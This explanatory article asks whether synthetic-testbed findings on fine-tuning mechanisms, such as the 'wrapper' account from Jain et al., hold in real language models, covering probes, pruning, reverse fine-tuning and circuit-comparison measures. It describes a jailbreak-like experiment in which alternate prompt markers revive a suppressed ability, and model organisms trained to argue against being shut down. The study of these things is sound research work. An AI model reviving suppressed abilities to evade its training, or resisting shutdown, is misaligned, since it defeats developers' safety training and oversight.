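# Do fine-tuning findings from synthetic testbeds hold in real language models?

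## What a synthetic testbed is and how it differs from a real language model

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. It uses a smaller dataset and usually a lower learning rate, so each step changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) less. Before fine-tuning, the model only continues the text it receives. Developers fine-tune it to answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

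The effects of fine-tuning inside the model are harder to establish. Fine-tuning might build a new mechanism, meaning an internal computation that produces the new behaviour, or it might leave the old mechanism running and change only what the model does with the result. Researchers have studied this question in synthetic testbeds. These are small models whose abilities the experimenter built in, or whose training data the experimenter generated by rule, so the experimenter knows what the model should compute. Real language models, the ones people use, learned from large amounts of natural text, and nobody has a specification of what they compute.

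### Inside a transformer

Both kinds of model are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this architecture as standard in OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in some testbeds, single letters. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks.

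*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the process in terms of a residual stream, a running sum with one vector per token, to which every layer adds its output. Each block contains an attention layer, made of several heads that work in parallel, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), made of simple units called neurons. An attention head moves information from one token's vector to another's, while an MLP processes each token's vector separately. Both read from the stream through a linear projection. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

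Information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer removes it. An old result can therefore remain there after fine-tuning even when the model's answers no longer reflect it, so we cannot tell from the answers alone whether the mechanism that produced it is gone.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge text collection, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the true token more probable, which produces the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) fully documents one example, a family of models built at the Allen Institute for AI with 7 or 32 billion parameters, or weights. The base models learned first from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, then from 100 billion more tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and finally from long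 documents.

Several methods go under the name of fine-tuning:

- Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective and applies it to pairs of prompts and good responses, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarizes it.
- Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters.
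- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score comes either from a second model fitted to human preferences or from a fixed rule, such as a check that a sum is right.

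Developers often use more than one of these methods on a model before releasing it. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then rule-scored reinforcement learning.

### Three testbeds, from least to most realistic

The most artificial testbed involves no pretraining. Tracr, a compiler written at Google DeepMind (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), translates a short readable program directly into transformer weights. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input x, a, c, x, the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP writes a 1 into a dimension labelled "is x" wherever the token is x. An attention head then averages that dimension over the positions so far and writes the result into another labelled dimension. The residual stream has 14 dimensions,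 12 of them for the input, and no two variables share a dimension.

The experimenter knows a compiled model's mechanism completely, because a person wrote it, but the model is less realistic. Lindner and colleagues point out that their programs cannot express the graded changes to next-token probabilities that circuits in real models often make. (A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on one task.) They also warn that results in compiled models may not generalize to trained ones.

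Researchers have complete knowledge of a compiled model only as it was compiled, so they still have to measure what fine-tuning changes. When Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting model into fewer dimensions, it still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. The compressed model had learned a different encoding for the target positions.

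Most of the synthetic claims at issue here come from *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). Jain, Kirk and colleagues used Tracr to compile a model of three blocks, with one attention head each, that counted the letter a in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count b. Before fine-tuning, they had to add a little random noise to the weights, because a compiled model has so many zero weights that training becomes unstable. The models in *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) are between compiled and ordinary models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues train transformers to follow a known circuit while preventing the components outside it from affecting the output.

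A second kind of testbed learns its abilities from strings that a probabilistic context-free grammar generates. Such a grammar is a set of replacement rules with probabilities. The generator begins with a start symbol and keeps replacing capital letters until only small ones remain. In this tiny grammar each alternative has probability one half:

```
S → A B   or   B A
A → a b   or   c
B → b A   or   c a
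```

One run goes from S to A B, then to a b B, then to a b b A, and ends with the string a b b c. This run takes four choices, so the string has probability 1/16. To make a counting exercise, the experimenter puts markers for "count" and "b" before the string and adds the answer, 2, after it.

Small transformers learn such languages well. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), two-block models trained on three different grammars produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that their models also closely matched the probabilities of a harder grammar and did not depend on memorizing a small set of patterns.

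Jain and colleagues adapted that set-up. Their model had about 3 million parameters, in six blocks of six heads each, and learned five counting and indexing tasks on 250-letter strings of a, b and c. They controlled how often the model had to count each letter. In some pretraining runs, b was the letter to count in 0.1% of exercises, and in others it was 30%. The experimenter therefore knows the right answer to every input and exactly how much the model trained on each task, but no longer specifies the mechanism, which the model learns in training.

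The third testbed, *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023), consists of short English stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in words a three- or four-year-old would understand. Each prompt specified three words drawn at random from a list of about 1,500, and often a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending, because the stories were repetitive without such constraints. Eldan and Li suspected that small models write poorly because ordinary corpora cover too much, so they narrowed the range of content but kept the grammar and reasoning. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters trained on these stories wrote fluent stories of several paragraphs, which models with about 125 million parameters trained on broad corpora rarely do. One variant, TinyStories-Instruct, puts instructions such as a summary or a list of features before each story.

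TinyStories is a borderline case because no formal rule generates its stories, but it still counts as a testbed because the experimenter controls how the stories are generated and has labels for what went into them. Jain and colleagues used the labels to study one ability, writing a story with a plot twist, in models of 91 million parameters. They could also pretrain a second model on a corpus without any twists and use it as a control. Pretraining a second web-trained model for this purpose is usually too expensive. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 GPUs.

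Jain and colleagues worked with procedural tasks because it is unclear what abilities a language model has and what data it has seen. Olmo 3 mostly resolves the uncertainty about data, since its developers released the data and the intermediate checkpoints. Its abilities are still unclear, because a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens comes with no list of the abilities a model can learn from it or how much training it provides in each.

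### The question, and why an answer might not carry over

Suppose a model can count the letter a, and we fine-tune it to count b on strings that all have exactly one more b than a. The model could learn a new mechanism for counting b, or it could reuse the old one by counting a and adding one. Both solutions score perfectly on that data, so we can tell them apart only by looking inside the model or testing it on a string that breaks the pattern.

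Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly preserves old abilities and adds a small, localized transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. This matters for safety because, if training a model to refuse works this way, the unwanted ability survives and later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose could expose it again.

We can test directly whether real models behave the same way. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, including stage-by-stage comparisons for three of them. It concludes that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. That sounds like reuse, though a change in readout is a broader idea than a small, localized wrapper.

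Some evidence suggests that synthetic findings about architecture also hold in real language models. In a later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested conclusions from models under 100 million parameters on models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, and they largely held. One conclusion concerned Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. In every transformer setting tested, the worst run with these layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them.

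This is encouraging, but an architecture is fixed before training starts, whereas the effect of fine-tuning depends on what the model has already learned. The same gain had generally not been visible at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The more useful lesson may be that when a synthetic finding fails to appear in a real model, it may be false there, or the experiment may be too small or too noisy to detect it.

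### Four things that can be synthetic

A study's model, pretraining data, tuning data and test prompts can each be synthetic or real, so a single label for the whole study is too coarse. A model is synthetic in the strict sense when its weights were set by a program rather than learned through training. The table classifies the three set-ups of Jain and colleagues, with Olmo 3 for contrast.

| Set-up | Model | Pretraining data | Tuning data | Test prompts |
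|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled counter | Synthetic: weights from Tracr | None | Synthetic: random letters | Synthetic: random letters |
| Grammar-trained counter | Trained | Synthetic: grammar strings | Synthetic: grammar strings with letters added to control the counts | Synthetic: same kind of strings |
| Story model | Trained | Synthetic: stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Synthetic: the same corpus without twists, in some versions with altered instructions | Synthetic: instructions in the corpus format |
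| Olmo 3 | Trained | Mostly natural | Mixed, including synthetic reasoning examples | Mostly standard benchmarks |

Many experiments fall between these rows. A researcher can take a real language model, tune it on computer-generated sums and test it on sentences made from a template. If the result matches those from the testbeds, the reason could be that real models work like small ones, or that narrow, regular tuning data leads any model to learn the same shortcut. The label "natural" is also imprecise. The later stages of Olmo 3's base training deliberately include instruction data and written-out reasoning, so its base model has already been trained on material that resembles fine-tuning data.

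When a testbed and a real model disagree, at least five differences could be responsible, and they usually come together.

- Size: the grammar-trained counter has about 3 million parameters and the smaller Olmo 3 has 7 billion.
- Superposition: a real model may store more features than it has dimensions, so that they overlap, while a Tracr model keeps every variable separate.
- Breadth of data: five tasks on three letters leave far fewer old abilities to build on than the web does.
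- Length of training: the story model's 30,000 steps covered about 3.9 billion tokens, roughly 1,500 times fewer than Olmo 3's pretraining.
- Objective: Jain and colleagues tuned on correct answers or selected stories, whereas many real models also go through DPO and reinforcement learning, which compare or score whole responses.

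## The synthetic findings, stated so that they can be tested

Whether an old ability counts as surviving fine-tuning depends partly on how we define "ability". Jain and colleagues define it using the model's internal activations as well as its answers. All the data in their experiments is synthetic, from the pretraining data to the test prompts.

### Abilities and their relevance

They split every input into a part that names the task, such as "count b", and a part that holds the data, here a string of letters. An ability is a fixed function f from strings to answers, for example the function that returns the number of a's. To find out whether a model has it, the experimenter takes the activations at some layer and trains a single linear layer to turn them into the right answer. The model has the ability if, for every input that names the task, there is a layer l at which

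```
Read_l(M(x)) = f(string)
```

Here M is the model, x is the whole input and Read_l is the trained linear layer.

Under this definition, a model can have an ability and never display it, as the wrapper account describes. The definition also ties an ability to a range of inputs. Jain and colleagues give the example of a circuit that can add only 8-bit numbers. They call the definition idealized and do not expect every ability of a pretrained model to meet it perfectly.

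A limitation of this definition is that a linear layer can pick out a count that nothing later in the model uses. A successful readout therefore shows that the information is present, but not whether the model still bases any answer on it. This is one reason to look for evidence besides probes.

An old ability f is strongly relevant to a new task if some transformation g of its result gives the right answer, g(f(string)), on every input the task could involve. It is weakly relevant if g(f(string)) is right only on the small dataset used for fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues give the example of a model that has to continue a film review in the same spirit. Recognizing sentiment is strongly relevant to this task, while spotting negative words is weakly relevant, because "not" often appears in bad reviews but also in praise such as "definitely not bad".

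An old ability is neither if no simple g fits even the fine-tuning data. Jain and colleagues don't name this case, but it matters for some of their results.

They call g a wrapper when they can find particular components, usually in the second half of the model, that seem to carry it out. They say the ability has revived if removing the wrapper, either directly or through further training, restores the old performance.

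### Counting a and adding one

When every fine-tuning string has exactly one more b than a, like the first one below, the model can get the number of b's by counting the a's and adding one. This shortcut fails on the other two strings.

| String | Number of a's | Number of b's | Count a, add 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a c b b a b | 2 | 3 | 3 (right) |
| a a c a b a | 4 | 1 | 5 (wrong) |
| b c b b c b | 0 | 4 | 1 (wrong) |

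Under the definitions, f counts the a's and g adds one. Together they give the right answer on the fine-tuning data and the wrong answer elsewhere, so the ability to count a's is weakly relevant. For a model that already counts b's, f counts the b's and g changes nothing, so that ability is strongly relevant.

Jain and colleagues test every model twice, on strings that keep the pattern and on strings that do not.

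### What the experimenters varied

The grammar-trained model counts a given letter in the last 40 positions of its string. Jain and colleagues pretrained it for up to 200,000 steps and then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps on counting b alone. They varied three things:

- How often b was the letter to count in pretraining: 0.1%, 10% or 30% of counting exercises. The letter a accounted for 99.9%, 90% or 50%.
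- How many fine-tuning strings had exactly one more b than a: none, 50%, 80% or all of them.
- The learning rate: a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. The appendix lists these as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ and adds a third, larger rate of 10⁻⁴.

The pretraining frequency of b controls relevance. The ability is called weakly relevant when b is rare, since the model has little except its a-counter to build on, and strongly relevant when b is common. This works, but it ties relevance to how well the model can already count b before fine-tuning. At that point, the model with 0.1% of exercises on b counted b correctly 27% of the time, and the other two did so 99.9% of the time. The models in the strongly relevant settings therefore had almost nothing left to learn from fine-tuning, so it is not very surprising that they can still count a.

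Even when the frequency of b is fixed, pretraining can produce a weakly or a strongly relevant ability, depending on how long it lasts. With b in 10% of exercises, a model counted b correctly 16% of the time after 50,000 steps of pretraining and 99.9% of the time after 200,000.

### What the tuned models could do

The next table gives accuracies for models pretrained for 200,000 steps and then fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. "Patterned" strings have exactly one more b than a.

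| b in pretraining | Fine-tuning strings | Counts b, patterned | Counts b, unpatterned | Counts a, unpatterned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none patterned | 79.7% | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| 0.1% | all patterned | 100% | 0% | 17.5% |
| 10% | none patterned | 87.3% | 99.9% | 85.3% |
| 10% | all patterned | 100% | 3.6% | 13.5% |
| 30% | none patterned | 95.4% | 100% | 97.5% |
| 30% | all patterned | 100% | 19.6% | 41.2% |

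After training only on patterned strings, the rare-b model got all of them right and none of the others, as the shortcut predicts. The two models that could already count b nearly perfectly mostly lost that ability on unpatterned strings after the same training, even though it was meant to teach them to count b.

A less regular dataset weakened the shortcut, but only at a high enough learning rate. With 80% of the strings patterned, the rare-b model reached 86% on unpatterned strings at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁶ it reached only 9%, although it was almost perfect on the patterned ones. Small steps seem to lead to the solution nearest the existing model, even if that solution fails on some of the training data.

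These are all facts about behaviour, and they leave open whether the a-counter is gone.

### Pruning and probing

To look for the old ability, counting a, inside the tuned model, Jain and colleagues removed whole neurons and checked whether the ability came back. By neurons they mean rows of a weight matrix. They chose which to remove using a standard approximation of how removing weights changes the loss on the old task. Setting a weight w to zero changes this loss by roughly −w × G, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to w, so removing the weights with the largest positive w × G should reduce the loss most.

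When the rare-b model had been fine-tuned with the smaller learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a and correspondingly lowered its accuracy on counting b. A six-block model of this width has roughly 10,000 such neurons in the standard layout, so the removed neurons are a very small share of the network. Jain and colleagues conclude that these neurons are the wrapper, which turns a count of a into an answer about b, and that the old answer reappears without them.

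The effect is even clearer in the compiled Tracr counter, where removing a single weight raised accuracy on counting a by more than 60%, though only after fine-tuning on patterned data. Jain and colleagues checked the distribution of the edited model's answers and found that it still gave many different ones, so the gain did not come from outputting one common number.

I would read the pruning result a little more narrowly than they do, were it not for the probes. <br>

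The search for neurons used the correct answers to the old task, so it shows that a small edit can restore counting a's, but it doesn't necessarily show that the edit undoes what fine-tuning did. Running the same search on a model that never learned to count a's would be a useful control.

The probes do not depend on such a search. Jain and colleagues trained a linear layer on the output of each of the six blocks, at the position where the model gives its answer, to predict the number of a's. In most settings the probes recovered the count about as well as they did in the pretrained model, and their accuracy rose similarly from block to block. Accuracy dropped when a rare-b model was fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and the appendix reports more damage at 10⁻⁴. The count of a's was easier to recover when the fine-tuning data contained more patterned strings. That fits the wrapper account,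 since a model that counts a's and adds one still has to count a's.

Two further experiments were designed to suppress the old ability more strongly. In one, Jain and colleagues trained the model to answer incorrectly, giving the number of b's when the prompt asked for the number of a's. Probes could still read the number of a's.

The other experiment imitated a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it not to do. In pretraining, three different markers all meant "count". One appeared with all three letters, and the other two appeared only with a. Fine-tuning then taught the model to count b, using only the marker shared by all three letters. Afterwards the model failed to count a when the prompt used the shared marker. Its counts of a were perfect with either of the other two markers, provided b had been common enough in pretraining. Even when the prompt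 used the shared marker, probes found the count of a around the middle layers, so the model was still computing it, but the later part of the model did not pass the result on.

### Reverse fine-tuning

If fine-tuning had erased the a-counter, the model should take about as long to relearn it as a model that never had it. Jain and colleagues tested this by training the tuned models to count a again, at a lower learning rate than fine-tuning had used. They chose a lower rate because an ability that returns after very small changes to the weights was probably not erased.

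The control was a model pretrained to count b and then trained to count a. This is a fairly demanding comparison, since the control could already count and only had to change the letter.

| Starting model | Steps until it counts a well |
|---|---|
| Tuned, b common in pretraining (strong relevance) | 100 to 1,000 |
| Tuned, b rare in pretraining (weak relevance) | about 3,000 |
| Control | 4,500, and only at the larger learning rate |

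The first gap is large, but the second is only a third (3,000 steps against 4,500), and the rare-b models are the ones in which the pruning experiments located a wrapper. The comparison is somewhat stronger than the step counts suggest, because the control never reached perfect accuracy at the smaller learning rate.

The ability also came back after harsher fine-tuning. Grammar-trained models fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ recovered it even when the reverse fine-tuning used a small learning rate. Models trained to give wrong answers recovered it about as quickly as the others. Results were similar on a second task, finding the position of a letter's sixth occurrence.

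### Stories without twists

Counting letters is a long way from writing English, so Jain and colleagues repeated the probing and reverse fine-tuning on their TinyStories models. They tried to remove the plot-twist ability in three ways:

- Filtering: fine-tune on the corpus with every twist story taken out.
- Filtering with mix and match: also replace the label "foreshadowing" in the instructions with "twist", so that the word points to a different feature.
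- Filtering with randomization: also add the "twist" label to stories that have none, so that the model learns to ignore the request.

Then they trained each model, including the control that had seen no twist stories in pretraining, on stories that all had twists. They classified the models' stories with a version of GPT-3.5 tuned to recognize twists, which was right 92% of the time on held-out stories. The table gives the share of stories with a twist.

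| Model | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, larger rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Randomization, larger rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Mix and match, larger rate | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, smaller rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Randomization, smaller rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Mix and match, smaller rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
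| Control, never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 30 steps the six tuned models wrote twists 73% of the time on average, and the control 31%. After 3,000 steps there was no difference.

The "before" column, however, shows that filtering alone left twists in 44% to 69% of stories, so those models had not lost the ability and we can learn little from their quick recovery. Randomization is the fair test, because it brought the rate down to the control's 12%. After 30 steps, the randomized models reached 44% or 56%, compared with 31% for the control. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, the gap between 56% and 31% is only four stories, and the odd fall from 88% to 50% in one row is probably noise.

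The loss (how badly a model predicts the text) is steadier evidence. On twist stories, the tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Consistent with this, probes showed that fine-tuning at the smaller learning rate removed no meaningful amount of information about whether a story had a twist, and fine-tuning at the larger rate removed a little. For other features, such as a bad ending, the tuned models and both pretrained models barely differed, so the small loss of information was specific to twists.

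### Where fine-tuning did change the computation

The Tracr experiments show how much the wrapper account depends on the conditions. The attention maps in a compiled counter are easy to read. Before fine-tuning, the relevant head attends to the letter a, so Jain and colleagues could check whether it switched to b.

| Learning rate | Fine-tuning strings | Counts b, patterned | Counts b, unpatterned | Attention after fine-tuning |
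|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | none patterned | 1.2% | 27.2% | Still on a |
| 10⁻³ | all patterned | 94.3% | 2.2% | Still on a |
| 10⁻² | none patterned | 96.3% | 98.8% | Mainly on b, some left on a |
| 10⁻² | all patterned | 98.3% | 0.2% | Still on a |
| 10⁻¹ | none patterned | 100% | 100% | Old pattern distorted |
| 10⁻¹ | all patterned | 100% | 0.7% | Still on a |

The attention changed, and the model learned to count b in general, only when the learning rate was high enough and the data offered no shortcut. Without that shortcut, counting a didn't help with counting b, so the model had to build a way to do it. Where the attention stayed the same, the model had either learned the shortcut or failed to learn the task. The compiled counter therefore gives no example of a model that learned a general new skill and left the old mechanism untouched.

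Reverse fine-tuning at a very small learning rate restored the old attention after unpatterned fine-tuning at 10⁻², but not after 10⁻¹, the highest rate.

A second compiled model shows that fine-tuning can also change earlier parts of the network. The model picks out the fifth-largest letter in a list. Its first block sorts the letters, and its third block reads off the one at the right rank. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to return a different rank. The ideal wrapper for this task would keep the sorting and change the reading. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the model did this and reached 91% accuracy when fine-tuned and tested on unpatterned strings. At 10⁻³, fine-tuning damaged the sorting step and accuracy was 28%. At 10⁻¹, accuracy was 99% although the sorting was still distorted, so the model had presumably found another way to do the task.

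These learning rates do not carry over from one testbed to another. The Tracr models were trained with a different optimizer from the grammar-trained ones, and "large" and "small" are relative to each set-up. But the direction of the effect has held up in later work. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that a higher learning rate deepens the temporary loss of old facts in a testbed of invented biographies.

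The grammar-trained models also provide an exception. After fine-tuning on unpatterned strings at 10⁻⁵, the rare-b model learned to count b almost perfectly, but its accuracy on a fell to 10%. Pretraining length made a similar difference. With b in 10% of exercises and the same fine-tuning, accuracy on a stayed at 85% in the model pretrained for 200,000 steps but fell to 11% in the one pretrained for 50,000.

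### Five claims

The wrapper account combines several claims that can be true or false separately. A model might keep its old ability but change in thousands of places, or it might change in only one place, but early in the network. The numbered list below gives each claim's prediction and the evidence that would count against it.

1. **The old ability persists.** After fine-tuning, the model still computes the old result internally, even when its answers no longer show it. In the testbeds, linear probes recovered the count of a. The claim fails if the result is no more readable than in a control model that never had the ability.

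2. **The change is small and localized.** A few components carry the difference between the old behaviour and the new. In the testbeds, removing 5 to 15 neurons, or a single weight, brought the old behaviour back. The claim fails if no small set of components has this effect, or if an equally small edit works just as well on a model that never had the ability.

3. **The change sits in later layers.** Early and middle layers go on computing what they did before, and the second half of the model transforms the result. This has the thinnest support of the five. It rests mainly on where the wrappers turned up and on the count that probes found in the middle layers, and the damaged sorting step is a counterexample.

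4. **The old ability returns quickly.** Reverse fine-tuning restores it in fewer steps than a comparable model needs to learn it for the first time. The test requires such a control, at the same learning rate, and an ability that fine-tuning has really suppressed in the model's behaviour.

5. **All of this depends on relevance and learning rate.** Claims 1 to 4 should hold best when the model has an old ability that fits the fine-tuning data and the learning rate is low. They should weaken when there is nothing useful to reuse, or when the rate is high. A real model that builds a new mechanism under those conditions therefore agrees with the synthetic findings, and only a researcher who knows both the relevance and the learning rate can tell agreement from contradiction.

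## Choosing a test: what counts as the same mechanism after fine-tuning

Each of the five claims needs its own test, and the choices below are best made in order, before seeing any results. For example, suppose a model trained on web text can judge whether a film review is positive, and we fine-tune it to answer the same prompt with the film's genre instead.

1. Pick one of the five claims. Here it is claim 1, that the old ability persists, so the tuned model should still work out whether the review is positive.
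2. Write down the result that would refute it. In this case, a probe reads the sentiment from the tuned model no better than from a model that never learned to judge it.
3. List which parts of the test are synthetic. The pretraining data and the reviews are natural, and the prompt template is synthetic.
4. Choose a measure that fits the claim. A probe suits this one, but a claim about where the change sits needs a comparison of components.
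5. Choose the controls. This test needs a model that never had the ability. A test that removes components also needs a random set of components to remove.
6. Fix the threshold. We might require the tuned model to keep at least half of the base model's advantage over the control.

If the probes are right 92% of the time in the base model, 70% in the control and 84% in the tuned model, the tuned model has kept 14 points of the base model's 22-point lead over the control, or 64%, and the claim passes. Without a threshold, one researcher could report the same 64% as survival and another as damage.

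### What "toy model" can mean

The third step is easy to get wrong because researchers use the same words for different things. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) applies lessons about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from one research area to another. Its "toy models" are simple behaviours taught to two real language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, rather than small synthetic transformers. The behaviours are putting the final answer in a box, showing concern for animal welfare, and arguing against being shut down. For the last two, GPT-4.1 wrote the initial training answers, so the tuning data is synthetic.

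In alignment training, which teaches a model to follow its developer's principles, a behaviour spreads further if the training data also gives the reason for it. After training on boxed answers to maths questions, Qwen3-4B boxed its answers to other questions only 10.3% of the time. Adding a sentence that stated the general rule before each training answer raised this to 94.5%. But a neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes raised it to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why. Without that control, the stated rule would have seemed to cause the whole increase.

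The other two lessons come from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. First, training on another model's answers can damage a model's abilities. In alignment training of Qwen3-32B, mixing in the model's own answers to unrelated prompts prevented most of the damage, as measured on hard science questions, and kept the trained behaviour. Second, later harmless training can erase a trained behaviour. It undid up to 88% of the change in a version of Qwen3-32B trained only on example answers, and up to 39% in a version first trained on documents about the principles. Each figure comes from a single run.

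All these transfers are between real language models, so they don't show that a result from a grammar-trained counter carries over to a web-trained model. de la Fuente and Conmy also measured behaviour, not mechanisms.

Synthetic test prompts can also mislead, because a circuit found on clean prompts may be only part of what the model uses on messier ones. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares the circuits that protein language models use to complete repeated sequences. The circuits for synthetic and identical repeats did not fully recover performance on approximate repeats, while the circuit for approximate repeats contained most of the other two.

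### Faithfulness

Comparing answers is the simplest measure, but it covers only the inputs we test. As *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) points out, a mechanism can reorganize unnoticed if its predictions on those inputs stay the same. Researchers therefore look for a circuit in each model and first check its faithfulness. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, use this formula:

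```
faithfulness = 1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)
```

F(M) is the full model's performance, and F(C) is the circuit's performance on its own. If the model scores 80 and the circuit scores 72, faithfulness is 90%.

A circuit can have high faithfulness even when the model is bad at the task, because it can reproduce the model's mistakes too. Wang and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4B, which was trained on natural text, on arithmetic problems generated by rule. Before fine-tuning, the model did poorly, yet circuits with 5% of its connections had a faithfulness of 78% on addition and subtraction and mostly above 80% on the other tasks.

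This also means that a faithful circuit found before fine-tuning can be entirely different from one found after. A better test of whether the mechanism survived is to disable everything in the tuned model except the components and connections of the base model's circuit, then measure faithfulness.

"Disable" can mean several things. Researchers replace the signals from outside the circuit with zeros, with averages, or with activations from another prompt, which they call resampling. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, built pairs of equally large circuits and checked which one more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts. They worked partly with pretrained language models and partly with the semi-synthetic models of InterpBench. On one task for a pretrained model, completing a year so that it is later than the year in the prompt, faithfulness preferred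 the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and in 53.4% when zeros replaced the signals. (For this task they counted valid years, not agreement with the model.)

Part of that gap is expected, because their check on new prompts also used resampling. But even with resampling throughout, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13% to 24% of pairs of circuits from four standard discovery methods. A small difference in faithfulness between two circuits is therefore weak evidence, and a comparison of two models should use the same replacement in both.

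### Overlap of nodes and edges

The next measure compares the circuits themselves. In a circuit, the nodes are components such as attention heads, and an edge from one node to another means that the second reads what the first wrote. The Jaccard index divides the number of items that two sets share by the number in either:

```
J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. In the example below, the base and tuned circuits both consist of heads A, B, C and D and have six edges each. "In" is the input and "out" is the prediction.

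| Edges | Base circuit | Tuned circuit |
|---|---|---|
| In both circuits | in → A, C → D, D → out | in → A, C → D, D → out |
| In one circuit only | A → B, B → D, in → C | in → B, A → C, B → C |

In the base circuit, head D combines a result that came through heads A and B with a separate one from head C. In the tuned circuit, C combines the results of A and B and passes them to D. The node overlap is 4/4, or 1.0, but the edge overlap is 3/9, or 0.33. A researcher who compares heads will report that the mechanism survived, while one who compares edges will report that fine-tuning mostly rewired it.

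The node count can also hide a change in what a single head receives. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a pen to". One head played the same general role whichever name came first, but the signals it received were completely different for the two orders.

Edge overlap can be low even when the tuned circuit keeps every edge of the base circuit. If the base circuit has six edges and the tuned circuit keeps them all and adds six more, the overlap is only 6/12. The wrapper account predicts roughly this pattern, so a test of it should also report recall, the share of the base circuit's edges that the tuned circuit contains. Recall in this example is 1.0.

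Wang and colleagues track circuits through training with a related measure, the change rate. They count the edges (or nodes) that enter or leave the circuit between successive checkpoints, average these counts, and divide by the number of edges (or nodes) in the initial circuit. An edge that leaves and later returns counts twice, so the rate can be high even if the first and last circuits are identical.

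### When different wiring does the same job

Low edge overlap would be good evidence of a new mechanism if each mechanism had only one circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether each mechanism does have only one, without any fine-tuning. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and pretrained on natural text, a synthetic copying task in which the model should predict D after A B C D … A B C. They drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common in the pretraining data, and added a fifth, mixed set for comparison. They extracted three circuits for each set in each model, 75 in all.

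The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges. But edges found only for one frequency band also helped on the others, and a core of edges shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeated extractions from the same band produced different circuits that worked equally well. The discovery algorithm seems to return one of several adequate sets of edges, and small differences in the input can change which one.

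Makou and colleagues also checked that their circuit comparison can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a synthetic task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from memory". In six of these models, removing components directly had already shown that the two rules relied on different parts of the model, and the circuit comparison detected the difference too.

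They also found that a circuit's measured accuracy depends heavily on which connections are kept when it is run. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, while others keep only the connections that the algorithm selected. Keeping every outgoing connection raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

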